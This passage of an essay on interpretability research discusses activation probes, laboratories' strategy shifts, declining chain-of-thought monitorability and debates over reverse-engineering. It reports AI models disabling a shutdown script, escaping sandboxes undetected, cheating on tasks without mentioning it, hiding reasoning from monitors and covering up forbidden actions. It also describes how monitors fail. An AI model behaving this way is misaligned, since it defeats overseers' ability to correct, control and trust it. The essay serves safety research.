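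A probe also covers only the behaviour that people labelled. The hospital could train one on a few hundred answers in which its dosing model failed to account for dialysis, but that probe might well miss an error caused by misreading a laboratory's units. If it flagged an answer, a pharmacist would know that the answer resembled earlier mistakes, but not why the model gave that dose.

Labels are hardest to get for misbehaviour that a model conceals. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitoring activations has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, citing Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A text-only monitor will miss more as this continues, but developers have few confirmed cases of concealed misbehaviour to train a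 probe on.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, which are easy to collect, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 or more positive examples, the extra negatives made almost no difference to the AUC. For spam, having a language model write one or two new examples for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but writing ten or twenty for each made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the language model's style.

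This is encouraging, but spam is an easy concept for a language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that success on it does not guarantee success on new and complex kinds of misbehaviour. They also measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If a model misbehaved in one answer in 10,000, about 99 of every 100 alarms at that rate would be false, even if the monitor caught every case.

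## Why two laboratories moved away from full reverse-engineering

Google DeepMind's probes screen requests to Gemini, although nobody has reverse-engineered the model, that is, worked out its full mechanism from its weights and activations. Two of the researchers behind the probes, Kramár and Engels, belong to a team that used to pursue full reverse-engineering. The team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from this goal. A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had traced Haiku's diagnosis of preeclampsia, announced a similar change.

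### What Google DeepMind's team concluded

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call their new approach pragmatic interpretability. They choose problems that, if solved, would help make very capable AI safe, and they measure progress on tasks with a clear result. Their opening example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering showed that a perfect test score was misleading.

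They give two reasons. AI had advanced so quickly that safety problems they once discussed in theory now appeared in real models, where they could study them. They also found, when they reviewed the field's successes, that researchers had achieved them with a very incomplete understanding of the models, and near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach.

The team's experience with SAEs was a major reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to turn any activation into something people could read. It measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a better score mattered or how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. SAEs did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests on unfamiliar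 prompts, and the results were also poor when researchers used them to try to make a model forget chosen knowledge. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs good for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

The researchers now begin most projects with a proxy task, a measurable job on today's models that stands in for a goal on future ones. Success at a good proxy task would convince them that they had come closer to the goal. But they may succeed at the proxy without making that progress. For example, a lie detector that reacts to a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test of such cases and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

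They also try the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it not to resist. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, and it seemed to be confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, rather than trying to preserve itself. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They didn't need to examine the model's activations, but only because it had written its reasoning down.

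The team has kept probes, steering and some open-ended exploration. It aims to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working, and to drop it if it shows no promise. Nanda and colleagues cannot rule out that full reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and money, and they do not want everyone to stop pursuing it. But they expect curiosity-driven basic science to attract more effort than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. Team members disagree about how much priority such research should get.

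### What changed at Anthropic

Lindsey says Anthropic's team historically focused mainly on fully understanding models. It planned to break them into interpretable components and explain how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved outside the laboratory, attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Someone has to investigate such incidents and explain their causes to the public. This often depends on working out what the model was "thinking" or what in its context led to a decision, and interpretability researchers are used to such questions. Lindsey also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and to predict how training will shape later models.

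The team still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training. Its tools for reading activations partly come from this work. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved Jacobian lens builds on a study of what Anthropic calls a mental workspace, which holds internal thoughts that do not appear in Claude's output. According to 新浪网 (Sina)'s *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary on Lindsey's post, the team does not yet consider white-box monitoring reliable enough to be the main defence, but finds it useful for catching problems that text-based monitoring might miss.

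The two teams work somewhat differently. Nanda and colleagues asked Lindsey about his methods and report that his group explores a strange behaviour freely until it understands what is happening. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

The two laboratories also stress different reasons. Google DeepMind's team moved away partly because it had tried full reverse-engineering and the goal still looked remote. Anthropic's Lindsey puts more weight on urgency. A team can postpone a feasible project to do more urgent work, so Anthropic's decision alone is weak evidence about whether full reverse-engineering is possible.

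### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Developers oversee AI agents largely by having another language model read what the agent does and what it writes while reasoning. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the opportunity to monitor this reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* still described reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

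Within a year, the warning had started to come true. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can oversee the model through its written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary from September 2026, points out that OpenAI had no white-box technique to use instead, though it was investing in other methods.

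The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the problem across several developers' models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), gives figures from three of the tests.

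In the first, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take the student up to about six minutes.

In the second, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

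The third test told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them (0.36 × 0.45). AISI had tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

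The sandbox result shows that recent models can get past a monitor that sees only their actions. Because that monitor never read the models' reasoning, the result doesn't measure what is lost when written reasoning becomes less informative. The mathematics result is more relevant, since a model that can silently do work that would take a student 40 minutes could also silently plan something harmful. But it shows only what a model is able to do. A separate AISI study comes closer to showing how models ordinarily behave. Every model that AISI tested for cheating on its tasks tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in its reasoning.

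All this strengthens the case for reading activations, but not necessarily for explaining a whole model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors as a way to stop an agent before it causes harm. To do that, a monitor has to be quick and usually right, but it doesn't have to account for every step in the agent's reasoning. AISI also says that other methods can't yet fully replace readable reasoning.

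### The argument for full understanding

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse transformers, defended the ambitious goal of full reverse-engineering in the same month that Google DeepMind's team gave it up, though he was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a program and inspect everything in it. Without one, they insert commands to print individual values and have to guess the rest. Each printout rules out a few explanations, but with a debugger they can discover that they were wrong about something they never thought to check.

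Gao's other reason is that future systems may be very different from current ones. If developers know why a safety technique works, they have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. A technique that merely scores well today could fail without warning. He also thinks the field is making progress, because researchers are finding simpler circuits and testing them more strictly.

One reply to Gao was that the goal is unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about a model, because a capable model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person could hold. Even if the person only needs to answer one question at a time, and can take as long as necessary, they can't be certain of the answer without showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. According to the same reply, if Gao would accept an answer that is well supported but not certain, his ambitious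 programme starts to look like the pragmatic one.

A critique posted on a forum in 2026 raises another objection to the pragmatic programme. It distinguishes two standards for judging research, understanding a model and improving a safety measure. Work on activations takes a lot of resources, and pragmatic researchers compare it with less demanding methods that never look inside the model. Projects continue if they win that comparison, whether or not anybody learns how the model works. The critic expects the second standard to replace the first over time. Researchers would then make slower progress than people who only want better scores, and would learn less about models than people who only want to understand them.

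The critic's main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), whose descriptions are sometimes invented. No one can tell which part of an activation led to a given phrase, either. So the tool doesn't explain a mechanism, and a monitor that relied on it might report thoughts the model never had. The critic seems right about what NLAs fail to explain. But agents using an NLA found a planted flaw without any training data, while agents using an SAE did not, so the NLA has succeeded on at least one of the two measures.

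Google DeepMind's team anticipated part of this criticism. Its proxy tasks can test understanding, for example by requiring researchers to make a surprising prediction from their explanation and check it. The team also concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs. A commenter on its announcement went further and asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of a theory they had not yet invented. That point is fair for individual discoveries, but it doesn't help a laboratory decide how many of its researchers should do undirected research.

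### Whether the goal was a mistake

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the field started from a false assumption. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Such systems have huge numbers of parts with many weak connections, and scientists understand them through higher-level patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott put large AI models in the same category. People often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, so a model of similar complexity may not have a step-by-step reason that a person could follow either.

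They also point to the field's record. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image model's decision. A 2020 paper found that these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values, so the maps could not have reflected much of what those layers had learned. The sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to share a theme, but the theme disappeared when researchers used a different collection of text. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on more than a decade of such work as roughly nonexistent, and recommend spending less on it.

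The critics prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. This is close to the steering in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where some of the most useful directions came from contrasting two prompts. Google DeepMind's new programme uses similar tools. The critics and the pragmatists therefore agree about much of the daily work, and disagree mainly about whether anyone should keep trying to explain what these tools leave unexplained.

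In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, the Stanford researcher who later criticised Cammarata's claims about readable neurons, responds to sceptics who think that networks are too complex to understand. He argues that people designed and built these systems, which are closed and deterministic, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. But ARC's 432-parameter model is just as closed and deterministic, and most of its neurons remain unexplained.

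Potts has a better answer to the complaint that interpretability never improves anything. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining an image classifier to build a better one. Researchers later found attention heads that continue repeated patterns in text, which led to better designs for a different type of language model. Potts also rejects the idea that larger models will make such insights pointless. Language models can now read very long texts partly because researchers studied how transformers keep track of word order and found a method that scaled better.

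Potts concedes the most on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes without tracing any circuit, and fixed the problem by changing its training and instructions. Potts wrote that he had no success story. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it fail. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to break down as the stakes rise.

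Two months later, the Sonnet 4.5 audit provided something close to the story he lacked. It did not require a circuit, which Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably welcome as much as Potts would.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

Amodei published his essay in April 2025, when he thought interpretability was on the verge of a breakthrough. The company aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he expected interpretability to become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

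With the start of 2027 only weeks away, Anthropic does not appear to have published a measurement against the first goal. Its tools are now part of release audits and have uncovered faulty training data and a planted flaw. But the audits gave no warning of the 2026 break-ins, and Anthropic called its evidence from activations about those incidents inconclusive. If Anthropic had reached the goal, it would presumably also trust white-box monitoring as a main defence. The public evidence therefore suggests that Anthropic has not reached the goal and gives little reason to expect that it will on time.

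The goal is also hard to check, because nobody has a list of all the problems a model could have. Anthropic could approximate such a list by planting a varied set of flaws in a model. If auditors found at least 15 of 20 planted flaws, they could claim with 95% confidence that their method detects more than half of such flaws. A method that detects exactly half would find 15 or more only about 2% of the time. The auditors would still have to argue that planted flaws resemble natural ones.

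In Amodei's view, every advance in interpretability helps people diagnose models a little better, even if the field loses its race with AI capability. Missing the deadline would therefore not refute his case for the research, but it would weaken any plan that depended on having a reliable diagnosis by then.

### Whether useful explanations can be short

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. Summarizing the model in a paragraph would mean compressing it by a billion to one. They reason that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short summary would also leave out the unusual cases, which account for much of the danger.

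This argument is more persuasive about whole models than about single behaviours. The rule "The recommended dose falls when kidney function falls, whatever units the laboratory uses" can be stated in one line. The argument that a model obeys it could be millions of lines long, which is acceptable if a program can check them. Gao and the critics disagree about whether such arguments exist for large models and, if they do, whether checking one would take less work than running the model on every input.

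The small models give evidence for both sides. Gross and colleagues used a mechanism to shorten a proof about four million times, but the shorter proof allowed an error rate nearly 60 times the true one. Gao's weight-sparse models had circuits small enough for a person to read, and researchers used one to correctly predict a failure on long lists. However, such models need at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

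Hendrycks and Hiscott would have to reconsider if a short published explanation of one behaviour in a current commercial model predicted failures on unusual inputs that ordinary testing had missed. Gao's case would be weaker if AI agents with plenty of computing power still could not explain ARC's 432-parameter model. A short program can do that model's task, so the complexity of the outside world would not account for the agents' failure.

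### Whether partial understanding is enough

The pragmatists think partial understanding can remove a good deal of risk, though they don't claim it can guarantee anything. How much a partial finding helps the hospital depends on what it wants to do with it. If researchers show that its dosing model ignores dialysis, the hospital can have a pharmacist check every dialysis patient's dose. This is a sensible precaution even if nobody understands the rest of the model. But if they show that the model took dialysis into account for 20 patients, the hospital can't safely stop those checks, because for the next patient another part of the model might override the mechanism that accounts for dialysis.

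Researchers who only partly understand a model can often justify adding a safeguard, but seldom removing one. The published successes mostly fit this pattern. Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 gave people a reason to distrust a good score, and the Russian answers from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 led researchers to faulty training examples. The shutdown experiment was an exception because it replaced an alarming explanation with a harmless one. Nanda and colleagues could test their explanation directly by changing the prompt, but the result applies only to that setting.

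Developers could test Gao's prediction that poorly understood fixes will fail without warning. They could take a steering direction or a probe that works on one model, try it on several later models and new kinds of task, and record when it stops working and whether anyone expected the failure. If such fixes usually lasted, or gave clear signs before they failed, there would be less need for the deeper understanding he wants. If they failed suddenly in new settings, the pragmatists would have a reason to move some of their effort back to reverse-engineering.

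### Whether internals can show that a danger is absent

Amodei hopes for a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, so that a clean result would be informative. The 2025 post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* began as a response to the claim that only interpretability could reliably detect deception in advanced AI. One commenter on the post notes that researchers in AI control, who try to limit the harm a hostile model could do, usually assume that such detection fails. They prefer to establish that a model cannot do something dangerous, which people can test by asking it to try as hard as it can.

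As models gain abilities, it becomes harder to argue that a model is safe because it is unable to do something dangerous. Mythos 5.2 can already escape a weak sandbox, so developers who want to release it have to show either that other barriers would hold or that the model would not try to escape. Its activations might help support the second claim.

No current method comes close to showing that a large model contains no dangerous mechanism. Verifiers have reached such conclusions only for small models or small regions of input. A statistical claim would be more realistic. To claim with 95% confidence that their detection rate is above 95%, auditors would have to find all 59 of 59 planted flaws. The test should also include models without planted flaws, to measure false alarms, and models trained to hide their flaws from the auditors' tools.

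If the tools found the hidden flaws, that would be strong evidence for Amodei's view, because a deceptive model might conceal its aims in a similar way. If they found most ordinary flaws but few hidden ones, they would still help find accidents, such as the faulty training examples, but would offer little protection against a model that had learned in training to deceive its auditors.

### Whether AI researchers will do the work in time

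Reverse-engineering may be too laborious for people but feasible for millions of AI agents. According to Sina's commentary, Anthropic's agents have made early progress in locating components linked to misaligned behaviour. Agents have also written descriptions of neurons, searched for planted flaws and proved properties of ordinary software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as their 2021–2025 average.

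The same agents also make AI more capable. If interpretability needs T years of work at today's pace and dangerous capability needs C years, and AI speeds them up by factors of a and b, interpretability arrives first only if

T / a < C / b, or a / b > T / C

Amodei wrote in his essay that a reliable diagnosis would take five to ten years and that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, then one to two years away. On those figures, T / C lies between 2.5 and 10, so AI would have to accelerate interpretability at least two and a half times as much as it accelerated capabilities. He also proposed changing the other side of the inequality by using export controls on chips to gain a lead of a year or two over China. The United States could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

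Agents work best where a program can check their results, as the mathematical proofs show. Explanations of a model are harder to check. For example, some of ADAG's labels were plausible but implied the opposite of the real effect. If thousands of agents produced explanations of that quality, people would have a lot to read and no easy way to tell which parts were wrong.

Researchers could measure whether agents are getting better at explaining models by giving them a new model with a planted mechanism every few months, having them predict its behavior on inputs they have not seen, and recording the largest model they can explain with a fixed amount of computing. If that size grew faster than commercial models do, Gao would have good reason for optimism. If it stayed at a few hundred or a few thousand parameters while agents improved at everything else, it would be hard to keep blaming a shortage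 of researchers.
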